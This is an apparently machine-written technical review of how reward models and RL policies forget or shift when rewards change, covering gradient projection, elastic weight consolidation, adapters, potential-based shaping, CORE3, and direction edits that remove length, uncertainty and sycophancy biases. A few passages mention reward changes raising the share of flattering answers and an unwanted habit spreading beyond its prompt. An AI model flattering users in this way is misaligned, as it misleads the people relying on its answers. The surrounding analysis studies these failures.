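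The original orthogonal gradient descent method, from *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019), is stricter. It stores a separate gradient for each of a selection of old examples, then removes any component along those gradients from every new update. This protects each example individually and needs no old data once the gradients are stored, but it also blocks changes that would have improved the old results.

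Strict projection is also impractical for a large reward model. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), the memory needed grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. With 8 billion weights at two bytes each, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes, and the 200 that Farajtabar and colleagues stored per task would take 3.2 terabytes. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that strict projection also works poorly when the old and new inputs overlap a lot, as two collections of prompts and images probably do. The looser rule was therefore a sensible choice.

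The two methods also use different gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues store gradients of the network's outputs, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero for examples the network already handles well. With the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair's gradient is multiplied by 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −1. The reference gradient therefore mostly reflects pairs that the old model got wrong or barely got right. Pairs with large margins can lose more margin before their ranking flips, but they contribute little to the reference gradient until their margins have shrunk.

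Elastic weight consolidation limits how far the weights move instead of which direction they move in. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, minimize

new loss + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ\* is its value after the old training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which approximates how sharply the old loss curves when that weight changes. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 0.5 if Fᵢ is 4 and about 0.001 if Fᵢ is 0.01. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized all weights equally, the network could not learn the new task properly.

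Unlike projection, this penalty pulls weights back after they have drifted, and it requires no old data once the developer has calculated Fᵢ. But it discourages every change to an important weight, including changes that would lower the old loss. It also treats each weight separately. If an old score depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, yet the penalty still discourages it. The penalty that reduced forgetting in the CPPO reward model follows the same principle.

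Farajtabar and colleagues compared all three methods on a small network that learned to read handwritten digits five times in a row, each time with the pixels shuffled differently:

| Training method | Accuracy on the first task, after all five | Accuracy on the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 92.4% |
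| Elastic weight consolidation | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| No protection | 60.6% | 92.4% |

Both kinds of projection preserved much of the network's performance on the first task, with little or no loss of performance on the last. The weak result for elastic weight consolidation may depend on the setup, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported only modest increases in error over many tasks of this type. Results from a network with two hidden layers of 100 units are also weak evidence of how a reward model with billions of weights would behave.

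### Protecting the average

A-GEM's single reference gradient protects the average loss on old pairs but can let the loss on individual pairs rise. Suppose a model has two weights, and two old pairs have loss gradients (2, 3) and (0, −3). Their average is (1, 0). The new gradient is (−1, 2), and its inner product with the average is −1, so A-GEM projects it to (0, 2).

With a step size of 0.01, the losses change as follows, to first order:

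| Update | First old pair | Second old pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection, (−1, 2) | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| With projection, (0, 2) | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |

Projection keeps the average old loss constant by further lowering the loss on the first pair. The loss on the second pair still rises exactly as much as it would without any protection. If it was 0.66, it rises to 0.72, and the ranking reverses because the loss at a margin of zero is 0.69. A developer who monitors the average old loss would see no change.

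Chaudhry and colleagues describe this trade-off between A-GEM and its predecessor, GEM, which checks the loss on each old task separately. GEM protects better in the worst case but may block a step that would have lowered the average loss. If each pair in the example counted as its own task, neither GEM nor strict orthogonal gradient descent would allow any movement. A real model can move in far more directions, so it is much less likely to be blocked completely, but each additional constraint leaves less room for the new concept.

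The reference batch can also miss a concept. Stage 1 used two old pairs on each of eight GPUs, for a batch of 16. If the pairs are drawn at random, a concept that appears in 1% of them is absent from the batch 85% of the time, and the projection then does nothing specific to protect it.

### What happened to the old judgments

Before stage 1, the developers also replaced the backbone, the pretrained network beneath the reward head. *HPSv3++* reports how often each version ranked test pairs correctly. One test uses HPDv3, the original HPSv3's dataset, and the other two use the new images.

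| Version | HPDv3 | Aesthetic quality | Text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 with the new backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1 | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2 | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Stage 1 lowered accuracy on the old test by 1.1 points and raised it on the new ones by 7.5 and 12.4 points. But much of this gain only recovered accuracy that had been lost with the switch to the new backbone. Aesthetic accuracy after stage 1 was only 0.2 points higher than that of the original HPSv3.

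The backbone swap looks like a silent change, because a developer who checked it only on HPDv3 would have seen a gain of 0.7 points and missed drops of 7.3 and 5.9 points on the newer images. However, the developers' data cleaning may have exaggerated these drops. They discarded a pair when the original HPSv3 and a second AI judge both disagreed with the annotators, which removed some of the original model's mistakes from the test. Suppose two versions each rank 68 of 100 pairs correctly, and the filter removes 10 pairs that the original got wrong. The original now scores 68 out of 90, or 76%. If the other version ranked half of the removed pairs correctly, it now scores 63 out of 90, or 70%, so the filter alone creates a gap of almost six points.

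The filter probably also made retention easier, because it removed some new labels that contradicted the old model. The developers did not report negative flips, so more judgments may have changed than the net loss of 1.1 points suggests.

Stage 2 froze most of the backbone and added a small network that estimates a generator's capability from its images. This estimate and the progress of reinforcement learning both adjust the score. The training data were the aesthetic pairs and unlabeled images from four generators. One loss ranked images from different generators, and others kept scores for the same prompt well spread out.

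It is unclear why accuracy on HPDv3 then rose by ten points. The model may have learned which generators tend to be better, which would help on older pairs that compare images from different generators. This can't explain the gain in text-following, where both images in a pair come from Qwen-Image and stage 2 used no text-following labels. Accuracy on HPDv3 also depended heavily on how the developers trained the small network. It was 77.8% when they trained the network beforehand and froze it, and 86.7% when they started it from random weights and trained it during stage 2.

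The large gain on HPDv3 did not extend to every older test. Accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.0% on the ImageReward benchmark. On PickScore it fell to 70.5%, from either 72.2% (as reported in *HPSv3++*) or 72.8% (as reported by Ma and colleagues). The choice of loss function, rather than the new data, may explain these declines. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead of their own version, which allows for uncertain labels, it scored 66.1% and 70.6%, respectively. Stage 1 also used the ordinary loss, although stage 2 went back to one that allows for uncertainty. *HPSv3++* reports these two benchmarks only for the finished model, so we can't tell which stage caused the declines.

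Tests of the trained image generators also gave mixed results. In a study with 100 prompts, people preferred images from Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3++ to images from Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. Training another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv3++ raised its score on GenEval, a test of whether images combine the requested elements correctly, from 0.870 to 0.903, while training with HPSv3 lowered it to 0.825. But CLIPScore, a cruder measure of how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.271 to 0.246 with HPSv3++ and only to 0.263 with HPSv3. Whether a developer would count the HPSv3++ result for FLUX.1-dev as an improvement or a regression in prompt matching therefore depends on which of these two measures they used.

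### The missing comparison

*HPSv3++* includes no run without projection in its main experiments or appendix. Every variant in the ablation starts from the same stage 1 model. The small loss on HPDv3 is therefore consistent with projection working well, but it can't be attributed to projection.

Other explanations are plausible. Stage 1 made a single pass through the new data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter of the rate used for HPSv3, so the weights may not have moved far enough to cause much forgetting. The old and new labels may also have mostly agreed, especially after the filter. If the gradients rarely conflicted, the projection rarely changed anything, but the developers don't report how often conflicts occurred.

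Two more runs would help show whether gradient projection is needed. One would train on the same new pairs without protection. The other would also mix in as many old pairs as the projection used. This second run matters because a developer who has the data for projection could replay it instead. Stage 1 took about two hours on eight GPUs, so neither run would have needed much compute.

The optimizer is another reason not to assume that projection worked as intended. Stage 1 used AdamW, a version of Adam. Adam bases each step on a running average of gradients, called momentum, and rescales each weight's step according to how large its gradients have been. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that networks learning a series of games catastrophically forgot earlier ones when the researchers passed projected gradients to Adam, because the resulting steps were no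 longer orthogonal. The researchers fixed this by projecting Adam's output instead. *HPSv3++* describes projecting the gradient and doesn't mention this correction.

Momentum alone can undo most of the protection in a given step. In the two-pair example, suppose the momentum is (−1, 1) and the optimizer mixes 90% of it with 10% of the current gradient. The result is (−0.9, 1.1) with the projected gradient (0, 2) and (−1, 1.1) without projection, so projection prevents only a tenth of the increase in the average old loss. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) proves more generally that projecting the gradient is equivalent to projecting the momentum only if the old momentum has no component in the protected directions. There is little reason to expect this when the reference batch changes at every step, as it did here.

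### When updates are already nearly orthogonal

In the sequential DPO experiments, earlier preferences weakened even though the old and new gradients were almost at right angles. The lowest average cosine between them was −0.007, so projection would remove a component only 0.7% as long as the update. But to first order, this component is the only part of the update that changes the average old loss. If it caused the damage, removing it could prevent much of the forgetting while barely affecting progress on the new objective. Bhandari and colleagues did not train with projection, so this is untested.

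If the damage came from the curvature of the old loss, projection would help less. Suppose the old loss equals half the squared distance from the best weights. By the Pythagorean theorem, a step of length 0.05 at right angles to the gradient raises this loss by 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 from any starting point. After 281 such steps, about the length of one training stage on HH-RLHF, the loss has risen by 0.35, even though every step was at right angles to the old gradient. Steps half as long would halve the increase over the same total distance, which fits Farajtabar and colleagues' finding that large learning rates weaken their method. Replay and elastic weight consolidation would both pull the weights back, while null-space edits avoid the problem within a layer because they leave its output on the protected inputs exactly unchanged.

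Another possible remedy is to change how the method measures angles between gradients. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) argues that the ordinary measure of orthogonality ignores how much an update changes the model's output probabilities, so it uses Fisher information to define which updates are orthogonal.

A different measure of angle would not help if the old pairs move in opposite directions and the reference gradient only tracks their average. This may have happened when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF. The average cosine was +0.028, so A-GEM's rule would have left a typical update unchanged, yet helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Bhandari and colleagues found that only 51.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved by the per-token measure.

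Developers could reduce this problem by computing a separate reference gradient for each concept they have validated, such as correct anatomy or legible text in images. This would stop gains on one concept from hiding losses on another, but each concept would need its own labeled pairs and another pass through the model at every step. Gains on some pairs within a concept could still hide losses on others, so developers would also have to count negative flips after training.

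## Changing the reward in robot and control tasks

The HPSv3++ reward model could be checked only against annotators' labels. In a simulated robot task, researchers usually write the reward as a formula, so they can measure how well a robot still does the original task after the reward is changed. Reinforcement learning theory also specifies exactly which additions to a reward are safe in every environment, but these exclude nearly everything a developer would want to add to a chatbot's reward.

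### Additions that never change the best policy

At each step, a robot in state s takes an action, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. It tries to maximize the total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some discount γ between 0 and 1. Careless additions to the reward can produce unwanted behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for riding toward its goal but lost nothing for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

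Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an addition never changes the best policy if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Any other addition can change the best policy, unless developers know something more about the environment. If Φ rises toward the goal and there is no discounting, the cyclist loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out, so a full circle earns nothing.

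The terms cancel because each intermediate state's potential enters the total twice, with opposite signs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁). After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and over an endless run the other term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

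Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that even when some moves are known to be impossible, the potential form is still the only safe way to change the reward, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining states it reaches next.

If a run ends after a fixed number of steps or at a goal, the potential of the final state remains in the total shaped reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the first state even though its true reward is lower. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this.

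When a chatbot answers a single prompt, the run has one step, with the prompt as the starting state and the answer as the action. With the final potential at zero, the only term that can safely be added to the reward is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer. It therefore leaves margins and rankings unchanged and cancels out of the KL-regularized policy. Treating each word of the answer as a separate step allows the potential to provide feedback on partial answers, but the total added for a complete answer is still −Φ(prompt).

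A new concept has to raise the scores of some answers to a prompt relative to others, so no addition of this kind can express it. With a particular old reward, the best answer might still stay best if its lead is large enough. But the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. In the GPT-4o example, the honest answer kept the highest reward while the share of flattering answers rose from 12% to 31%. No form of addition is always safe, so developers have to limit which scores the new concept changes.

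### FLoRA and the loss of a robot's original reward

One way to limit changes to a reward model is to freeze it and train only an adapter. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) did this for robots that had a learned reward and then had to adopt a new style, such as closing a drawer from the right. The reward model was a small network that scored each combination of state and action. It learned from pairs of short recordings, using a Bradley-Terry loss on each recording's summed scores.

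People rarely provide more than a few thousand preference comparisons, and these cover only a small part of what a robot can do. When Marta and colleagues trained the whole reward model on 200 new comparisons, it gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations. A robot trained with this model avoided the left side of the drawer but might push the table instead of closing the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

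The adapter replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where W is frozen and only B and A are trained. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries. With a rank of 16, B is 256 × 16 and A is 16 × 256, so together they have 8,192 entries, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so before training, the adapted model gives exactly the same scores as the original.

The researchers compared the adapter with three alternatives on six simulated tasks. The first fine-tuned the whole model on the new comparisons. The second, SURF, also trained the whole model but added data by using the model's own confident predictions to label new recordings. The third mixed the original comparisons with the new ones, a form of replay. The table shows the return on the original task under the true reward, for the larger number of new comparisons tested in each case.

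| Task (new comparisons) | Adapter | SURF | Old and new data | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer (400) | 4,622 | 4,203 | 3,663 | 3,412 |
| Press a button (400) | 1,825 | 1,941 | 1,638 | 1,290 |
| Press a button behind a wall (400) | 1,645 | 1,585 | 1,392 | 727 |
| Walker (100) | 686 | 632 | 622 | 333 |
| Cheetah (50) | 450 | 450 | 386 | 319 |
| Quadruped (100) | 191 | 187 | 131 | 118 |

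Policies trained with the fine-tuned reward model scored 26% to 56% below those trained with the adapter. All the policies started from scratch, so they had no earlier skill to forget, and the difference comes from the reward model. This is unusually direct evidence that damage to a reward model carries over to behavior. However, Marta and colleagues don't report the return before adaptation, so the table compares the methods but doesn't show how much each one lost.

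They also compared the reward functions directly in the drawer task, using EPIC distance. This measure ignores positive rescaling and potential-based additions, because neither affects the best policy. The distance from the original reward was 0.216 with the adapter, 0.257 with SURF, 0.311 with old and new data, and 0.327 with fine-tuning. EPIC distance is calculated from a correlation, which works out to 0.91 for the adapter and 0.79 for fine-tuning.

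The weak result for replay, which trains on old and new data together, is surprising given how well it preserved Meta's character reward model, and the paper doesn't explain it. Some of the gap may be noise, since each result averages five runs and the adapter's return in the task with the wall had a standard deviation of 628. Replay learned the new style better than the adapter in seven of the twelve settings, so the adapter's advantage was mainly in retaining earlier behavior.

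The new labels may have made retention easier for every method. A program generated them from the sum of the original reward and the style reward, with about 10% errors, so they also favored doing the original task. Labels from people who judged only the new style would not have favored the original task in this way.

The results on real robots were more mixed. A four-legged Spot robot had to keep following a person while staying on one side. It succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with the adapter, 75% with SURF and 10% with fine-tuning. SURF did best on success rate alone, but it nearly collided with the person in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the adapter.

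### How far an adapter isolates new learning

A reward model's old scores can change even when its old weights are frozen. The adapter adds BAx to a layer's output for every input x, so the output changes unless BAx is zero. For example, if a rank-one adapter with A = (1, 0) and B = 0.5 feeds a single output, the input (0, 1) keeps its old output, while the output for (1, 1) rises by 0.5. Training on new comparisons sets A and B without regard to the old inputs, so nothing keeps BAx at zero for them.

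The change is reversible, because removing the adapter restores the old reward model exactly. Developers can also adjust the adapter's weight. In the cheetah task, Marta and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and found that a higher weight improved the new style but worsened performance on the original task.

These advantages depend on keeping earlier learning outside the adapter. Bhandari and colleagues trained both preferences into the same adapter, which did not prevent forgetting. A developer who adds several concepts would need a separate adapter for each one, and Marta and colleagues leave combining adapters to future work. They also warn that an adapter may be too small for a change that requires updating most of the model.

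*Residual Reward Models* (2025) goes further and builds a new learned reward on top of the prior one. This worked far better than fine-tuning the prior reward with preferences, because fine-tuning failed to learn the new preferences. The reward model had first been trained on demonstrations with a different loss, and when the loss changed, the gradient fell almost to zero and the model barely changed. A model can therefore retain its earlier behavior because an update taught it nothing, so developers need to test the new concept as well as the old ones.

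### CORE3 and objectives that lose their reward signal

A robot may also have to keep pursuing an objective after its reward signal disappears. A self-driving car might lose the sensor used to reward it for staying in its lane. In *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learned five tasks in a row. Each task rewarded two objectives, and the researchers tested the agents on every objective they had encountered so far.

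CORE3 learns a reward model while the true reward signals are available. The model has a shared encoder and a separate output head for each objective. When a signal disappears, its head predicts the missing reward for each new step, and the policy trains on these predictions along with the true rewards for current objectives. CORE3 therefore needs no recordings from earlier tasks.

The method guarantees that if no predicted reward is off by more than δ, any policy's total return under the predictions is within δ/(1 − γ) of its true return. The policy that is best under the predictions therefore has a true return at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, that gap is at most 2, compared with a maximum return of 100 if each reward lies between 0 and 1.

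However, δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so it can't be determined from a sample. The reward model can also forget earlier objectives, because CORE3 trains only the heads for current objectives but keeps training the encoder that all the heads share. The predictions of a head that is not being trained can therefore drift. Li and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall in practice.

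They measured forgetting with hypervolume, which is larger when a policy can achieve better trade-offs between objectives. The table shows the average change in hypervolume for earlier tasks after training on later ones.

| Benchmark | No protection | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay of old steps | CORE3 | CORE3 with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | −12% | −14% | 0% | +2% | +3% |
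| Grid world | −44% | −58% | −14% | −17% | −7% |
| Ant robot | −27% | −35% | +1% | +11% | +34% |
| Hopper robot | −40% | −37% | −38% | +6% | +11% |

The unprotected policy also had a separate head for each objective, so separate heads on a shared network did not prevent forgetting. In one ant task, its performance on moving in a certain direction fell by about half after the reward for that objective disappeared. The later training signal did not measure this objective, so the researchers would have missed the loss if they had not kept the true reward for testing.

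Li and colleagues say that CORE3 outperformed the best baseline, replay, by 171%. That figure is the difference between the two methods' average improvements over no protection, 293% for CORE3 and 122% for replay. In relative terms, CORE3's average hypervolume was 77% higher than replay's, and only about 10% higher without the hopper benchmark.

CORE3 also requires knowing when the task changes. It combines objectives as a weighted sum, which, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out, cannot express a threshold. A developer who wants to improve helpfulness without letting honesty fall below its validated level needs such a threshold.

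Later methods try to avoid retraining when objectives change. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi, 2026) gives each objective its own policy. The policies bid at every step, and the highest bidder chooses the action. Developers can add or remove an objective by adding or removing its policy, without changing the other policies' weights. But a new policy can outbid the old ones, so behavior may still change. The method also assumes that the objectives are of the same kind, such as reaching different places.

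*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that takes an encoding of the reward as an input. After training on a hopper task with two objectives, the policy handled versions with three and four objectives, including jump height, without retraining. The policy's weights don't change, so developers can return to the old behavior by entering the old reward.

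### Replacing one reward with another in mid-training

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. If developers change the reward partway through training, the critic's estimates still reflect the old reward. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to handle this in a simulated task where a robot arm opens a cabinet. Training began with a reward for partial progress and later switched to one for the task itself.

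A hard switch changes the reward and keeps the critic. Shaping also adds a potential-based term to the reward, with the old critic's estimates as the potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, proves that for some simple learners, adding such a term has the same effect as adding the potential to their initial value estimates. So shaping carries over the old critic's estimates, including their errors. A reset keeps the policy but restarts the critic from random weights.

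The table gives the highest success score during training and the score at the end, averaged over eight runs.

| Switch at epoch | Hard switch | Shaping | Critic reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18, then 0.12 | 0.23, then 0.09 | 0.30, then 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.02, then 0.02 | 0.06, then 0.06 | 0.26, then 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.42, then 0.08 | 0.31, then 0.13 | 0.33, then 0.15 |

No method was best throughout. Resetting the critic gave the highest final score for the two later switches, but the critic's estimates also fluctuated the most with this method. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the new reward, but not that training will find that policy.

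The differences are also uncertain. In a separate comparison with eight runs, a hard switch at epoch 50 peaked at 0.39 instead of 0.18. Training on the final reward throughout peaked at 0.21, but runs varied so much that the difference from the hard switch was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Training on the final reward throughout also ended at only 0.02, so a late collapse can happen without a switch.

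This experiment measured success at one task and did not aim to preserve what the policy had learned from the first reward, so it is better evidence about training stability than about retention. Its method for comparing rewards is more useful here. Wu and colleagues copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and scored all the copies on the same task. At epoch 500, the comparisons were unreliable for every length of additional training they tried. By epoch 1,000, the comparisons were reliable if each copy trained for 200 or 400 more updates.

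### Using these results for language models

Chatbot developers could run a similar comparison before adopting a new reward model. They would briefly train one copy of the current policy on the old reward model and another on the new one, then test both on validated behavior. This would take less compute than training a full policy for each candidate. But a short run could miss a habit that builds up slowly, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models did, and a weak policy might not yet produce the answers that the two reward models score differently.

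The CORE3 guarantee is simpler for a single answer because there is only one step. If an update changes no score by more than δ, the answer that scores highest after the update is at most 2δ below the best answer under the old reward. Any two answers whose old scores differ by more than 2δ also keep their order. Developers would apply the limit only to answers that the new concept should not affect. They could check it on a sample, but a policy in training may produce answers outside that sample, where the limit might not hold.

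Developers could enforce this more strictly with an adapter that they switch on only for relevant prompts, leaving all other scores unchanged. The policy's behavior could still change on other prompts, as happened when the goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy prompt even though the reward applied only there. Advice about the critic applies only to algorithms that have one, such as PPO, not to GRPO or DPO.

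The biggest difference between these tasks and chatbot training is that a chatbot has no known true reward. CORE3's reward model learned to copy rewards it could observe. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) notes that this is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences. Marta and colleagues could still score the original task with the formula that defined it after the learned reward had changed. For honesty or tact, developers have only human labels or another model's scores, which may contain the same errors as the reward model being checked. Math and programming are closer to the robot tasks because developers can check answers automatically and directly measure any drop in performance.

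## Editing a trained reward model to remove a bias

A developer who finds a bias in a trained reward model, such as a preference for long answers, can try to remove the direction that encodes it instead of training the model further. The edit takes only a few hundred examples and can be undone by restoring the original weights, but it can also change judgments that were correct.

### Finding a direction and projecting it out

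A reward model with a linear head computes its score as w · h, where h is the internal representation of the prompt and answer, and w is the head's list of weights. For length, Fein and colleagues used the difference between the average h of verbose and concise math solutions, after a language model had rewritten the concise ones at greater length. Let p be that difference scaled to length 1. The edit replaces h with

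h − α (p · h) p,

where α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1, nothing along p remains. The equivalent edit to the head's weights,

w′ = w − α (p · w) p

adds no cost when the model runs.

In practice p rarely captures length alone. The instructions for the rewrites also included adding more explanation and detail in each step, so p may partly encode how complete an answer is. Suppose h has two entries, length and completeness, the head gives each a weight of 1, and the comparison yields p = (0.8, 0.6). Then p · w is 1.4, and a full-strength edit changes the weights from (1, 1) to (−0.12, 0.16).

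| Pair | Better answer minus worse | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short complete answer beats padded one | (−2, 1) | −1.00 | +0.40 |
| Long complete answer beats short, thin one | (2, 1) | +3.00 | −0.08 |

The edit corrects the pair in which the padded answer used to score higher. It also reverses the correct ranking of the pair whose longer answer was better, because it removed most of the weight on completeness and left a small penalty on length. Editing along exactly (1, 0), or slightly less strongly along the tilted direction (any α between 0.72 and 0.97), would have ranked both pairs correctly.

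### Length bias and its overcorrection

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. The table shows how often each model scored a correct math solution above a wrong one, before and after a full-strength length edit. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, close in length to the concise correct solutions and much shorter than the verbose correct ones.

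| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The newer models' bias against long answers was largest in AllenAI's model, where lengthening the correct solution lowered accuracy by 25 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the developers' data curation overcorrected. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't compare versions of the same model trained with and without the curation.

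The edit recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models while barely affecting accuracy on concise solutions. The gain in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. In DeBERTa, the edit closed the gap by bringing both accuracy figures to about chance. That model could not judge the solutions even before the edit, and its 83.7% accuracy had come from its preference for length.

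Whether the edit reduced length bias also depends on how the bias is measured. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores rose with answer length, and editing AllenAI's model increased the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. An increase would be expected after removing a penalty on long answers, but a developer who defined length bias as this correlation would conclude that the edit had made it worse.

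### Whether a five-point margin is strict enough

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to check whether their edits had damaged the models' other judgments. Mean accuracy across the five models was 70.1% before editing and fell to 69.3% in each of three cases, after the length edit, after an edit for position bias (favoring options at certain places in a list), and after a combination of edits. An edit for bias against expressions of uncertainty left accuracy at 70.1%.

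Every edit then passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points, meaning the data ruled out a loss larger than that. The margin was chosen because it was roughly the gap between the best and fifth-best reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

That gap is a better argument for a smaller margin. A reward model could fall from first place to around fifth and still count as no worse than before. Five points on 1,865 prompts is about 93 prompts, and if the benchmark's six domains were equally large, a loss confined to one domain would be 30 points there. The margin should depend on how much loss the developer can accept, which has little to do with how closely competing models are ranked.

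The measured losses were mostly well below five points, so the edits look better than the test alone would establish. But the average hides differences between models. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points after the length edit, so it would almost certainly have failed a two-point margin, while Skywork-Qwen-8B lost nothing. DeBERTa scored only 26.4% before editing, about what random guessing among four answers would achieve. It had little accuracy to lose, so its result is weak evidence of whether an edit preserves good judgments.

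Mean accuracy also misses changes that cancel out. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in which the uncertainty edit changed which answer a model preferred, although the mean stayed the same. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty, with an average of 3.3 on a ten-point scale compared with 2.4 for the previously preferred ones. So the edit worked as intended on unfamiliar prompts, but Fein and colleagues don't report how many of the changes were negative flips.

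In one Skywork model, the uncertainty edit also shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. If a developer trained a policy with the edited model without rescaling the scores or changing the KL coefficient β, the KL penalty would restrain the policy nearly four times as strongly relative to the reward.

### What else the edits removed

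An edit can remove useful information along with a bias. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should prefer higher confidence on the questions it judges correctly. The table shows the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness after they removed the directions for the three confidence levels at different strengths.

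| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the edit doubled calibration in Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork-Llama-8B. The two models that lost calibration were the two best calibrated before the edit, and their confidence directions probably carried information about whether an answer was right. At half strength, the edit harmed none of the five models.

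A model's score on a general benchmark can stay the same even when an edit damages its calibration. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2 both with and without a confidence edit, though Fein and colleagues don't state the edit's strength in that check. A developer would have had to measure calibration directly to notice the damage.

The uncertainty edit had a similar side effect. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the edit almost eliminated this penalty. But when a model knows the answer, a direct correct reply should still score higher than a hedged one. On math questions that Skywork-Llama-8B judged correctly, the direct reply scored higher 100% of the time before the edit and only 59.9% afterwards.

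The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question, found a direction that separated agreement from disagreement, and removed that direction. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, this reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on questions it had judged correctly without a suggestion. But it also reduced the model's agreement with correct suggestions, from 57.0% to 16.8%, on questions it had judged wrongly without one.

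Justified and unjustified agreement with the user are hard to separate. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 1.0 to an answer's score. On one question, the model would otherwise favor the right answer by 0.6, but the user suggests the wrong one, which now wins by 0.4. On a second question, the model would otherwise favor the wrong answer by 0.6, but the user suggests the right one, which now wins by 0.4. Removing the bonus corrects the first ranking but makes the second one wrong. To keep only the justified agreement, the edit would have to depend on whether the user is right, which a single direction for agreement does not encode.

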